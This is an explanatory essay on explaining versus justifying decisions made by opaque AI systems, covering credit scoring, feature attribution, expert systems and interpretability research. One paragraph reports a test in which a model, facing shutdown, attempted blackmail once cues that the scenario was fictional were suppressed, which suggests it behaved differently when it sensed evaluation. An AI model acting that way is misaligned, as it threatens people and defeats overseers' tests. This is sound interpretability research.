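# Explaining and Justifying the Decisions of Opaque Machines

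## What is the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it?

Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and universities use computer programs to score, rank and sort applicants. Some of these programs apply rules written by people. Many others are produced by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of past cases. The resulting program can be accurate even though nobody, including its makers, can follow how it turns a person's details into an output. Such a program is called opaque, or a black box. People who receive an unwelcome decision from one tend to ask why, and they may want to know either how the decision came about or what makes it right.

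An explanation describes how or why a system produced an output. A justification gives good reasons for thinking the output correct or acceptable, and can be epistemic or normative. Epistemic justification means good grounds for believing that an output is correct, for instance that a borrower really is likely to miss repayments. Normative justification means good reasons for treating a person as the decision does, including reasons to accept the rule behind the decision and the authority of whoever applies it. A decision can have either kind without the other. A lender might predict missed repayments very well from applicants' religion, even though using religion this way would be unjustified. Another lender might have a fair rule but apply it to the wrong person's credit file.

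Not all writers use these words in the same way, though they draw roughly the same distinction. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, count a justification as a type of explanation that appeals to purposes instead of mechanisms. In their example, a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian. Saying "it was the lawful and safe thing to do" justifies the stop without describing how camera images led to braking. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, contrast "descriptive" with "normative" explanations and use "justification" for the latter.

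### A refused loan

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, follow an imaginary credit-scoring program through many kinds of explanation. The program learns from the records of past borrowers and estimates the probability that a new applicant will fail to repay, so that 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst. One applicant has a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. The program's output is 0.8, and it breaks down as follows:

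0.4 (base value) + 0.2 (low income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

The bank refuses a loan to anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Tajouri and colleagues write the threshold as a letter, so this example uses an invented value of 0.5. The applicant's score is higher, so the bank refuses the loan.

The breakdown is a feature attribution, a method that divides an output into a share for each input. This one uses SHAP, which applies a rule from game theory for splitting joint winnings among players. The formula is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where f(x) is the output for applicant x, φ₀ is the program's average output over a set of applicants, and each remaining φ is the share of one input. If we reveal the applicant's details to the program one at a time, the best guess at the output starts at the average, 0.4, and moves with each new detail. How far it moves depends on what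 is already known. For example, the low income might add 0.3 to the guess when it is revealed first, 0.2 when second and 0.1 when last (these figures are invented too). Three details can be revealed in six orders, and income takes each position in two of them, so its share is the average of these effects, 0.2.

It is tempting to read the sum as if a clean record would have taken away 0.3 and brought the score down to 0.5, just low enough for a loan. That does not follow. The 0.3 measures the difference between knowing about the two defaults and not knowing whether there were any, and an unknown record is different from a clean one. (Whether shares of this sort are faithful to the computation inside the program is a further and disputed matter.)

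A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome for the applicant. In an example that Tajouri and colleagues give for a similar case, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had had a monthly income of at least 1,200 euros and no defaults in the past year. Finding such an explanation doesn't require access to the program's internals. Someone can change the inputs, run the program again and keep the changes that bring the score below the threshold, preferring small changes or ones the applicant could make. Several counterfactual explanations can be true at once. For example, a slightly higher income might also have been enough if the applicant had asked for a smaller loan.

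Both methods explain how the refusal came about, but whether the bank was right to refuse depends on considerations that are not included in the sum.

One question in justifying the refusal is whether the data are true. If the two defaults belong to someone else with the same name, the sum still accurately describes how the program reached 0.8, but the refusal rests on a mistake.

Another question is whether the score predicts default. If 0.8 is an accurate probability of default, about eighty of every hundred applicants with that score will fail to repay, and only real borrowers' later repayment records can show whether they do. The attribution can't show this, because its shares add up to the output for any program, including one whose scores are noise. Even if the program performs well overall, its score for this applicant may be unreliable. Tajouri and colleagues sketch a note to developers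 about a program that separates good from bad risks well in general and still makes many errors about people under thirty with low but stable incomes.

Even if income does predict default, we can still ask whether it ought to count. A lender that refuses poor applicants for that reason may help to keep them poor, which is one of the harms of credit scoring that Tajouri and colleagues list. The lender can answer that lending people more than they can afford to repay also harms them. The size of the number beside "low income" has no bearing on who is right.

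Finally, there is the question of whether the threshold is fair. Suppose the bank earns G on a repaid loan and loses L on a default. Lending to a person whose probability of default is p makes money on average if (1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently if p < G/(G + L). A threshold of 0.5 therefore suits a bank that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it loses nine times as much, the break-even threshold falls to 0.1, and even an applicant with the average score of 0.4 would be refused. This calculation counts only the bank's gains and losses. We can't determine from an estimate of risk whether the applicant's should count too, or who has the standing to decide.

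Epistemic justification concerns the truth of the data and the accuracy of the score, while normative justification concerns the use of income and the choice of threshold. The explanation is still useful, because an applicant who never learns that two defaults weighed heavily won't know to point out that they were somebody else's.

### Causes, motives and supporting reasons

Part of the confusion comes from the word "reason", which has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations the agent acts on. It separates both from explanatory reasons, which explain the act whether or not they favoured it or moved the agent. A government might tax sugary drinks because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones. The fact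 that the tax will reduce child obesity is still a reason in its favour, though it was not the government's reason. Othello's killing of Desdemona takes all three notions to describe. Her supposed infidelity moves him to kill her, the fact that he believes in it explains the killing, and nothing justifies it.

In the loan case, the causes of the refusal are the applicant's data, the numbers that training set in the program, and the threshold. The scoring program needs no motives, but the bank has them, and they may be prudence, profit, or a wish to be rid of a certain sort of customer. The considerations that support the refusal, such as the danger of a debt the applicant cannot repay, hold or fail to hold whatever anyone at the bank had in mind. The danger of default is what philosophers call a "pro tanto" reason for refusal, meaning one that favours an act but may be defeated by stronger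 reasons.

Philosophers disagree about whether an action can be justified when it rests on an innocent mistake. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a host who serves guests a cake without knowing that it is poisoned. Objectivists hold that the facts alone determine whether serving it was justified, so it was not. Perspectivists hold that what a person has reason to do depends partly on what that person knows or believes, so the host was justified. A bank that unknowingly refuses an applicant because of a stranger's defaults in the credit file is in the same position as the host. The dispute matters less in practice if we ask separately whether the bank deserves blame and whether the refusal should stand. A bank with every reason to trust the file may deserve no blame, but the applicant is still owed a correction.

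### Where the distinction comes from

Philosophers of science drew a related distinction well before there were computer programs. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps. He proposed that the theory of knowledge should instead study a "rational reconstruction", a chain of justifiable steps that replaces the steps somebody actually took. A mathematician's published proof is related in roughly this way to how the mathematician found it. Reichenbach's names for the two sides, the context of discovery and the context of justification, are still used, but later philosophers have reduced the distinction to two questions about any claim: how did someone come to accept it, and is it justified? Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts*, warns that this simpler version is not quite Reichenbach's own. Reichenbach's reconstruction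 describes a scientist's argument and may reproduce its errors, and he treats criticising the argument as a separate task. The warning also applies to machines, because a tidy chain of reasons leading from an applicant's file to a refusal may be neither what the program did nor a good argument.

In computing, the distinction dates from the time of expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, complained that such programs could print an account of what they had done but not of why it was reasonable. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, described a system meant to supply both, and defined a justification as an account of why a program's actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain".

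Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from MIT that recommended doses of a heart drug. Digitalis strengthens the heartbeat, but the poisonous dose is not far above the useful one, so the program cut the dose for patients with conditions that add to the danger, such as too much calcium in the blood. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some questions were about method, such as how the program had calculated a figure that looked low. One person asked why "we" wanted a temporary reduction. Swartout had to answer that question himself, explaining that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The trials were informal and he did not formally analyze them, so they show what kinds of questions arise but not how often.

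The old program could explain its method because its explanation routines translated its code into English. For example, it could report that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 if the calcium level was above 10. But the code did not record why calcium matters. Calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a life-threatening rhythm. The program could compute the dose without that fact. Swartout compares it to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

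His remedy was to have a second program write the first one and keep a record of its work. This automatic programmer starts from the goal of administering digitalis and splits it into smaller and smaller goals. It draws on a model of medical facts (for example, that high calcium and low potassium have the same effect) and on a set of principles about what to do. One principle is that a patient should get less of a drug if they have a condition that makes its harmful effects worse. The programmer derives the rule about calcium by matching this principle against the facts, and it stores the match. When a physician asks why the system asks for the calcium level, the system can use the stored match to cite the danger that calcium and digitalis share.

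The work also turned up an error. The old program treated myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, as one more condition that makes patients sensitive to digitalis, and it set a reduction factor of 0.67 for it. Swartout could not derive that step from the principle, because the effect of myxedema did not add to the effects of the other conditions as the principle required. According to the medical literature, myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, and the program should have accounted for this when calculating excretion. The old program's printout described its procedure for myxedema correctly, so a physician could have read it many times without noticing that the medical assumption behind the procedure was wrong.

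This is only one case, and the system's designer reported it. XPLAIN's justifications are also only as good as the facts and principles people put into it. Still, this is clearly a case where people found an error by asking for a justification after a full explanation had left it in place. The medical case was easier than the loan for two reasons. The medical rules had authors, who had reasons or could look for them, whereas nobody at the bank decided that two recent defaults should add 0.3. The doctor and patient also want the same thing, so a principle that serves the doctor's aim will usually satisfy the patient.

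A decision can be explained without being justified. The myxedema step was one example, and a parking ticket is another when the warden admits to having misread the date on a valid permit. A decision can be both explained and justified, as when a librarian declines to lend a sixth book because the limit is five and other readers are waiting. It can also be justified though nobody can explain it. People who recognise a friend's voice on the telephone are nearly always right, but cannot say how they do it. And a decision can be neither, like the mark on an essay whose teacher kept no notes, cannot remember what was wrong with it, and would have given it a better mark on another day. The sum explains the loan refusal, but nothing so far settles whether the refusal is justified.

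### Reasons that the recipient can accept

Tajouri and colleagues' account of justification is meant for conflicts like the one between the bank and the applicant, who want different things. They take it from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people settle claims by exchanging arguments, and Chaïm Perelman, a legal theorist who held that an argument succeeds when it wins over its audience. On their account, to explain a decision is to tell someone what actually happened in the decision process, so that they understand it. To justify it is to give reasons that are meant to establish its legitimacy and that the person affected can find reasonable. The bank explains its decision when it tells the applicant that their income is too low to cover the instalments safely. It justifies the decision when it adds that its policy is to keep people from taking on risks they cannot bear, that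 it sets the required income from statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that it offers other products or a later review to those who narrowly miss it.

They distinguish four models of explanation and justification. The technical model appeals to the scientific soundness of the method, and the norm-oriented model to a law or moral standard. The expressive model appeals to motives and values, and succeeds as a justification if the applicant shares them. In the communicative model, which they think most promising where interests diverge, the two sides debate the decision with each other. Each model works differently as an explanation than as a justification. For example, a norm-oriented explanation must cite the norms that really shaped the program, but a norm-oriented justification may cite a norm that played no part in the design, as long as the program complies with it. That is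 defensible for the same reason that the sugar tax can be a good tax whatever the government's motives were.

Tajouri and colleagues study Parcoursup, the French platform that matches school-leavers to university places. Rejected applicants lodge about 23,000 appeals a year with the education authorities. The platform's designers maintain that it complies with the law, which most of the applicants do not dispute. These applicants believe that good students have earned places on the courses of their choice, and an answer about legality does not address that belief. Tajouri and colleagues conclude that the attempted justification fails because it rests on norms other than the recipients' own.

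People can reject good reasons and accept bad ones, which is a problem for this verdict. If there are fewer places than good students, some good students will be rejected, and their disappointment does not show that the selection was wrong. Tajouri and colleagues themselves give an example of a bad reason that people might accept. A company's program rejects job applicants who live outside one affluent district, and the company tells them that it hires locally to support the community. That may satisfy many of them, but the address rule serves to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. Tajouri and colleagues call such a justification strategic. They describe something similar in admission to French Master's courses, drawing on research by Allouch and Espagnolo-Abadie. The rules forbid selection by grades, but one programme director in law said that selection in practice goes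 by grades, and rejected candidates get a note on the platform saying that their level was "satisfactory" where those admitted were "excellent".

A defender can reply that justification depends on the assent a reasonable person would give after deliberation, and Tajouri and colleagues do write at times of reasons that such a person could accept even while disliking the outcome. This is a better test, but it makes the quality of the reasons decisive. The actual applicant's assent becomes only evidence of that quality, so an applicant's unhappiness is weaker evidence that the justification failed. Hénin and Le Métayer, whose earlier work Tajouri and colleagues discuss, tie justification to an external standard such as a legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues think no such standard is necessary. An external standard does protect against accounts that are pleasant but don't justify the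 decision, though a legal standard can itself be unjust, so citing it cannot settle the argument.

The same difficulty arises for Kolářová and Schmude, who define justifications as descriptions of the norms and values that guide a system's deployment. One of their two sample designs is a sheet listing the principles behind a program that was to rate jobseekers for the Austrian employment service. They note that another sheet could report whether the program meets those principles in use. That sheet is surely more important, because without it readers learn only which principles the institution claims to follow. Kolářová and Schmude also expect people to accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they agree with the institution's aims. They cite a food-donation scheme in which those affected had helped choose the priorities and were then more willing to accept donations going elsewhere.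 Such acceptance is worth having, but an institution can win it just as well by announcing aims it does not pursue.

There is a real case for involving the affected person in normative justification, since a rule may be legitimate partly because the people who live under it have had a chance to argue about it. Epistemic justification is different, because persuading an applicant that the bank's policy is humane and its threshold sensible does not make the score of 0.8 a more accurate forecast.

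## What exactly is unknown about an opaque system?

A person whose loan application was refused may not know that the bank used a program. The branch manager knows that the program gave the applicant a score of 0.8, but not how it arrived at that score. The program's developer can look up every number it uses, but may still be unable to follow how those numbers combine to give 0.8. The program is opaque to all three, but they lack different knowledge, so information that would help the applicant may be useless to the developer.

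The most widely cited definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in science. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and it can end when that person learns more. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for processes that a person could never know in full because of the kind of being they are. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans.

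The definition leaves open which elements are relevant and what it takes to know them. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) revises it to address both questions. The paper first treats the process as a justification, meaning an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, so the relevant elements are the steps of the argument. It then replaces "knowing" the steps with having access to them and being able to survey them, that is, to check them all in a finite time. In this version, a process is opaque to someone who "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps of the justification". The paper's discussion implies that failing either condition is enough, although the "and" might suggest that a person must fail both. For example, a computer may discard its steps before anyone can read them, or a person may have a complete record but be unable to check it.

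The revision is less demanding in one way, because a programmer who already knows how a half-adder works (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) can take its result as given without following the currents inside. Durán and Formanek conclude that a program that prints "hello world" need not be opaque to someone who writes it in machine code and knows the hardware. The revision is also more demanding, because a person must both know what happened and be able to check that each step supports the next.

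That second demand doesn't fit a trained program well. When engineers simulate a bridge, the steps apply physical laws that they accept on other grounds, so checking the steps partly checks the result. The steps of the credit-scoring program are multiplications and additions. Someone could confirm that the computer carried out each one correctly and still have no reason to think that the applicant will default. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) adopts the revised definition because people who ask why a bank rejected them want a justification as well as an explanation. But it is clearer to use "opacity" only for the inability to know or follow the steps that led to an output, and to treat justification separately.

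Opacity also comes in degrees. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, defines it as the extent to which someone is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of a system's outcomes. We can understand how turning a volume switch changes the loudness without knowing the wiring. Vaassen adds that an explanation with too many causes can confuse us without improving our grasp.

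### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which Vaassen summarises, sorts opacity by its source. An institution may keep quiet about its system, the people affected may lack the technical skill to understand it, or the computation may be too complex for even the best-trained experts to fully understand.

The bank could remedy the secrecy by telling the applicant which details the program uses and where the threshold lies. If it fears that applicants would game the system or competitors would copy it, the bank could tell an auditor or a court instead. Müller calls opacity that comes from secrecy "shallow" because whoever runs the system could find out why it produced an output but has decided not to say.

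Disclosure does little for an applicant who cannot understand what the bank discloses. Such an applicant needs teaching, a plain-language explanation, or an expert to read the material for them. The expert needs access to the material first, so remedying a lack of skill often depends on disclosure.

Neither helps when the computation doesn't match the way people reason. Most of us can picture how the risk of default changes with income, and perhaps how that relationship differs between people with and without a stable job. A trained program may combine hundreds of details, with the effect of each depending on many of the others, and we can't picture that. We can use a simpler program if one is accurate enough, develop tools that find simpler patterns in the complex one, or give up on following the steps and look for other evidence that the outputs are right.

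The source of the opacity matters because a bank may call its program too complex to explain when it simply doesn't want to reveal a rule. Removing the secrecy may also uncover real complexity. Müller distinguishes "standard" opacity, where experts do not know what a system does, from "deep" opacity, where they could not know what it might do even with their best efforts.

### What people can know about a neural network

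A neural network is a program arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The claim that nobody understands such a network may be true of only some aspects of it.

The architecture is the plan of the network, including how many layers it has and how they connect. Its developers write it, so they know it exactly. Outsiders know it if the developers publish it. Otherwise, they may know only the general type.

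Developers hold the training data and can search it, but a large language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read. They may know where the data came from but not everything in it, or which passages led to a particular output. Outsiders depend on what the developer chooses or is obliged to reveal. The data matters to them because, as Müller points out, a program trained on biased records will reproduce the bias.

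The training objective is the quantity that training tries to increase or reduce, such as the error in predicting the next word of a text. Developers choose it and can write it as a formula. But the formula does not determine the method the network ends up using, just as a chess player's goal of winning does not determine how they choose their moves.

The weights are also known exactly, to the developer or, if the developer has released them, to anyone who downloads the model. In a very small network they can be all the explanation we need. Suppose an invented credit scorer has two inputs: x is 1 for an applicant with a low income, y is 1 for an applicant with recent defaults, and each is otherwise 0. It calculates

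a = max(0, x + y)

b = max(0, x + y − 1)

score = 0.2 + 0.1a + 0.4b

An applicant with one of these problems scores 0.3, and an applicant with both scores 0.8. The formulas show that the unit b is above zero only when both problems are present, so the network treats the combination as much worse than either problem alone.

This network has nine numbers, counting the ones and the zero, whereas large language models have billions. At one weight a second, a person would need almost 32 years to read the first billion, and would still not know what most of them were for. Each unit in the toy network has one job, but the units of a language model, called neurons, often have many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to "superposition", in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than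 it has neurons. A developer can therefore inspect every weight, repeat every multiplication and get exactly the same output, but still have no short, usable explanation of it.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) explains why the full record is not such an account. The question of why a car is red has many true answers, for instance that the car reflects light of a certain wavelength, or that its owner likes red. Which one explains it depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. A useful explanation has to be relevant to that purpose and put the person in a better position to act. A list of a billion weights meets neither condition for a loan applicant, and it is little help to a developer trying to find an error.

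Anyone who can run a system can measure its behaviour, and they know that behaviour about as well as they have tested it. How thoroughly they can test it depends on how many inputs are possible. A program that takes twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant has only about a million possible inputs (2²⁰), and a computer can try them all. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten pieces, so any test covers only a tiny fraction of them. This is one way of understanding Müller's deep opacity.

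The internal representations are patterns of numbers inside the network that stand for something, such as the language of a passage. The path to an output is the chain of representations that led from a particular input to that output. To study either, researchers need the weights, so they must work with the developer or use a model whose weights are public. As of 2026, they can identify many of the representations in large models, but far from all. They know least about the path to an output, though they have traced parts of it for selected inputs.

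### How researchers trace the path to one answer

Interpretability researchers try to find out which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describe a method for drawing the path to an output as a diagram called an attribution graph.

The models they study read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and score every token that might come next. The model keeps a list of numbers at each token's position and updates it layer by layer. One part of a layer, called attention, moves information between positions. Another part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes information at each position separately and contains the neurons with many jobs.

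The first step is to train a substitute for the MLPs, made of new units called features. Training minimises the squared difference between the MLPs' outputs and the substitute's, plus a penalty that grows as more features are active at once. When few features are active at a time, each is more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. The researchers identify what a feature stands for by reading passages of text that activate it.

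When the substitute for a small 18-layer model was tested on tokens that the original had predicted correctly but without great confidence, its top prediction matched the original's in half of the cases. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction for everything the features miss and copy the original's attention patterns. The substitute's output then matches the original's exactly for that prompt, though Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may still be produced by a different mechanism.

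The researchers can now calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is A = a × w, where a is the activity of the earlier feature and w is the strength of the connection. The contributions that reach a feature add up to its total input. The feature attribution for the loan was also a sum, but it directly linked the applicant's details to the score, while an attribution graph includes the steps in between. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less influential ones. The remaining graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so they group related features by hand to make a diagram that a person can read.

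The last step is to test the diagram on the original model. If the diagram is right, suppressing one group of features or activating another should change the output as predicted.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, though the researchers found that a shortcut also contributed.

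In this example the path also works as an argument, because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, both of which we can look up. A path inside a credit-scoring program, such as one from an applicant's postcode to a high-risk score, would usually explain the score without justifying it.

The method also showed that a language model can plan a rhyme before it starts a line. Training rewards the model for predicting one token at a time, which might suggest that it looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and changing them at that point changed the final word. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may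 not have planned, or the substitute may have had no feature for the word.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement of how much they learned, not a measured accuracy rate. Their published examples come from the successes, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can follow information from one position to another but can't explain why the model moved it there.

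### Reading the intermediate steps as words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, a method that takes less compute and does not require a substitute model. The lens produces a list of words for any point in the computation. The paper applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeats key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

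Suppose we take the list of numbers h at some layer and change one of them very slightly. The numbers at the final layer will change too, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of how much each final number changes for each small change in h. In a single text, this table mixes the model's general tendency to use a word with whatever is peculiar to that text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the tables over many positions in a thousand texts. If we call the average for layer ℓ J_ℓ, and the matrix that turns final numbers into scores for tokens W, the lens is

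lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. On average, h would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, the tokens at the top of the resulting list.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. In the middle layers, "spider" appears on the list, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the part of h that corresponds to "spider" for the part that corresponds to "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed to 6. Across fifty two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

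One worry is that the pattern for "spider" might already contain a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would show nothing about an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which the two swaps worked. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, typically by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. (They number the layers as percentages, which tells outsiders where in the model something happens but not how many layers it has.)

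Not everything the model does passes through these word-like representations. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among them. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that kept the text in Spanish must have been somewhere the swap did not reach. The word-like representations account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal numbers.

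The lens can still reveal things that ordinary tests of behaviour would miss. In an existing test scenario, an AI system learns that an executive intends to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the lens's list included words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. When the researchers removed the representations of these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs it still declined on ethical grounds, so the signs of a test were only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

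Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, whose weights outsiders do not have. But Anthropic invited comments from other researchers, and one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues consider the work an important step towards interpretability. They also recall the 2025 finding that a model's account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it actually added them, which is one reason to examine the computation instead of asking the model.

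Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures the model's representations only approximately and incompletely. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. The researchers can't interpret some lists, and in roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, which may be due to the model or to a weakness of the lens. They also can't predict which tasks will use the word-like representations. A harmful behaviour that had become automatic might bypass these representations, so the researchers don't claim that watching the lists is enough to detect it.

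The lens also depends on the model's vocabulary. A credit-scoring program that outputs only a number between 0 and 1 has no words into which the lens could translate its intermediate steps, so the same method would show only whether an internal pattern tends to raise or lower the score.

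## Do the explanations on offer show how an output was produced, or help people judge it?

Tracing the computation inside a large model takes specialists a long time, and a borrower who is refused a loan will not be given the resulting trace. Institutions that want to explain an opaque program's outputs usually use post hoc explanations, which people make after the output by probing or approximating the program. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the process that actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible and may contain good reasons for the decision, so nobody can tell that it is unfaithful just by reading it.

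### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

One way to explain a black box is to build a second, simpler program that imitates it. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, 2021) point out that developers fit the simpler program to the black box's predictions, not to the original medical data. The black box still makes the predictions, and the simpler program is used only to explain them. The imitation cannot be perfect, because then the two programs would be the same.

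The invented credit scorer with two inputs shows where the mismatch comes from. It gives 0.2 to an applicant with neither a low income nor recent defaults, 0.3 to an applicant with one of these problems, and 0.8 to an applicant with both. Suppose we try to imitate it with a plain sum, in which each problem adds a fixed amount. A low income must then add the same amount to everybody's score. In the real program it adds 0.1 for an applicant without defaults and 0.5 for an applicant with them, so no plain sum can be right about both. If all four combinations count equally, the sum with the smallest squared error is

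imitation = 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.3y

where x and y again stand for a low income and recent defaults. The imitation gives scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, all of which are off by 0.1. If the bank refuses anyone above 0.5, the imitation and the program still make the same decisions. If the threshold is 0.35, the imitation refuses everyone with a single problem, while the program accepts them.

We could fix this imitation by adding a term for the combination of both problems. But a real program may have hundreds of inputs that interact, and an imitation that included every interaction would be as hard to follow as the original. Many methods therefore aim to be accurate only for cases similar to the one being explained. One of the most popular, LIME, makes many copies of the applicant's data with slight changes, runs the program on each, and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. The sum describes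 how the program treats applicants similar to this one, and the next applicant may need a different sum.

Babic and colleagues warn that a tiny change in the input, such as a change to a few pixels of a medical image, might lead to a very different explanation. They say such explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better.

### Why two methods disagree about one case

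Feature attribution has a further difficulty. Suppose a program gives a score of 0.8 to anyone with recent defaults and 0.2 to everyone else. The bank also records income, but the program ignores it. Of 100 past applicants, 50 had low incomes. Of those 50, 40 had recent defaults, compared with 10 of the other 50, so the average score is 0.5. A new applicant with a low income and recent defaults scores 0.8. How much of that score is due to the low income?

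Anyone who uses SHAP has to settle what the program's output would be if some of the details were unknown. One way is to average over past applicants who match the details already revealed. Four in five applicants with low incomes had defaults, so revealing a low income first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.68. Revealing it after the defaults adds nothing. The share for income is the average of 0.18 and 0, which is 0.09. Another way is to fill in the unknown details at random from all past applicants, whatever is already known. Income then never makes a difference, and its share is zero. The two breakdowns are

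0.5 (base value) + 0.09 (low income) + 0.21 (recent defaults) = 0.8

0.5 (base value) + 0 (low income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) = 0.8

Both sums are correct, but the first measures what each detail would lead us to expect about the score, while the second measures what the program responds to. The first would mislead an applicant who wants to know whether a low income counted against them. But calculating the second involves filling in details at random, which can create people who could not exist, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The program's output for such a person may be meaningless.

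Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to five choices: how to represent a missing input, what to compare the case with, what path to follow from the comparison to the case, which altered cases count as nearby, and what quantity to preserve when passing credit back through a network. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. This is true in general, but it matters less when someone has a definite question. For example, 0.09 is the wrong answer if the question is whether the program used income.

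Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial of a loan and another in which it counted against the denial, and said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. But both explanations were of the same prediction, and its accuracy can't depend on the method used to explain it.

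Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. People with less training are unlikely to do better. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, mentions evidence that people who rely on SHAP often misunderstand it.

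An institution with something to hide can also use this freedom of choice to try several methods and publish the most flattering result. It may not even need to switch methods. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary attributions while barely changing the prediction.

### Faithful explanations with little information

A bank could tell an applicant that its program multiplies and adds numbers. That explanation is faithful, but it is true of nearly every program the bank might have used. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical test for whether an explanation is more informative than this.

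We start with the set of all functions that the program might compute, given what we already know about it. When we learn the output for one applicant, we can discard every function that would have given a different output. Call the remaining set F_predict. When we receive an explanation, we can also discard every function that would have had a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

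Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict)

Here Rad stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If an explanation rules out a few functions but those that remain can still fit random labels as well as before, we have learned very little about how the program treats other cases.

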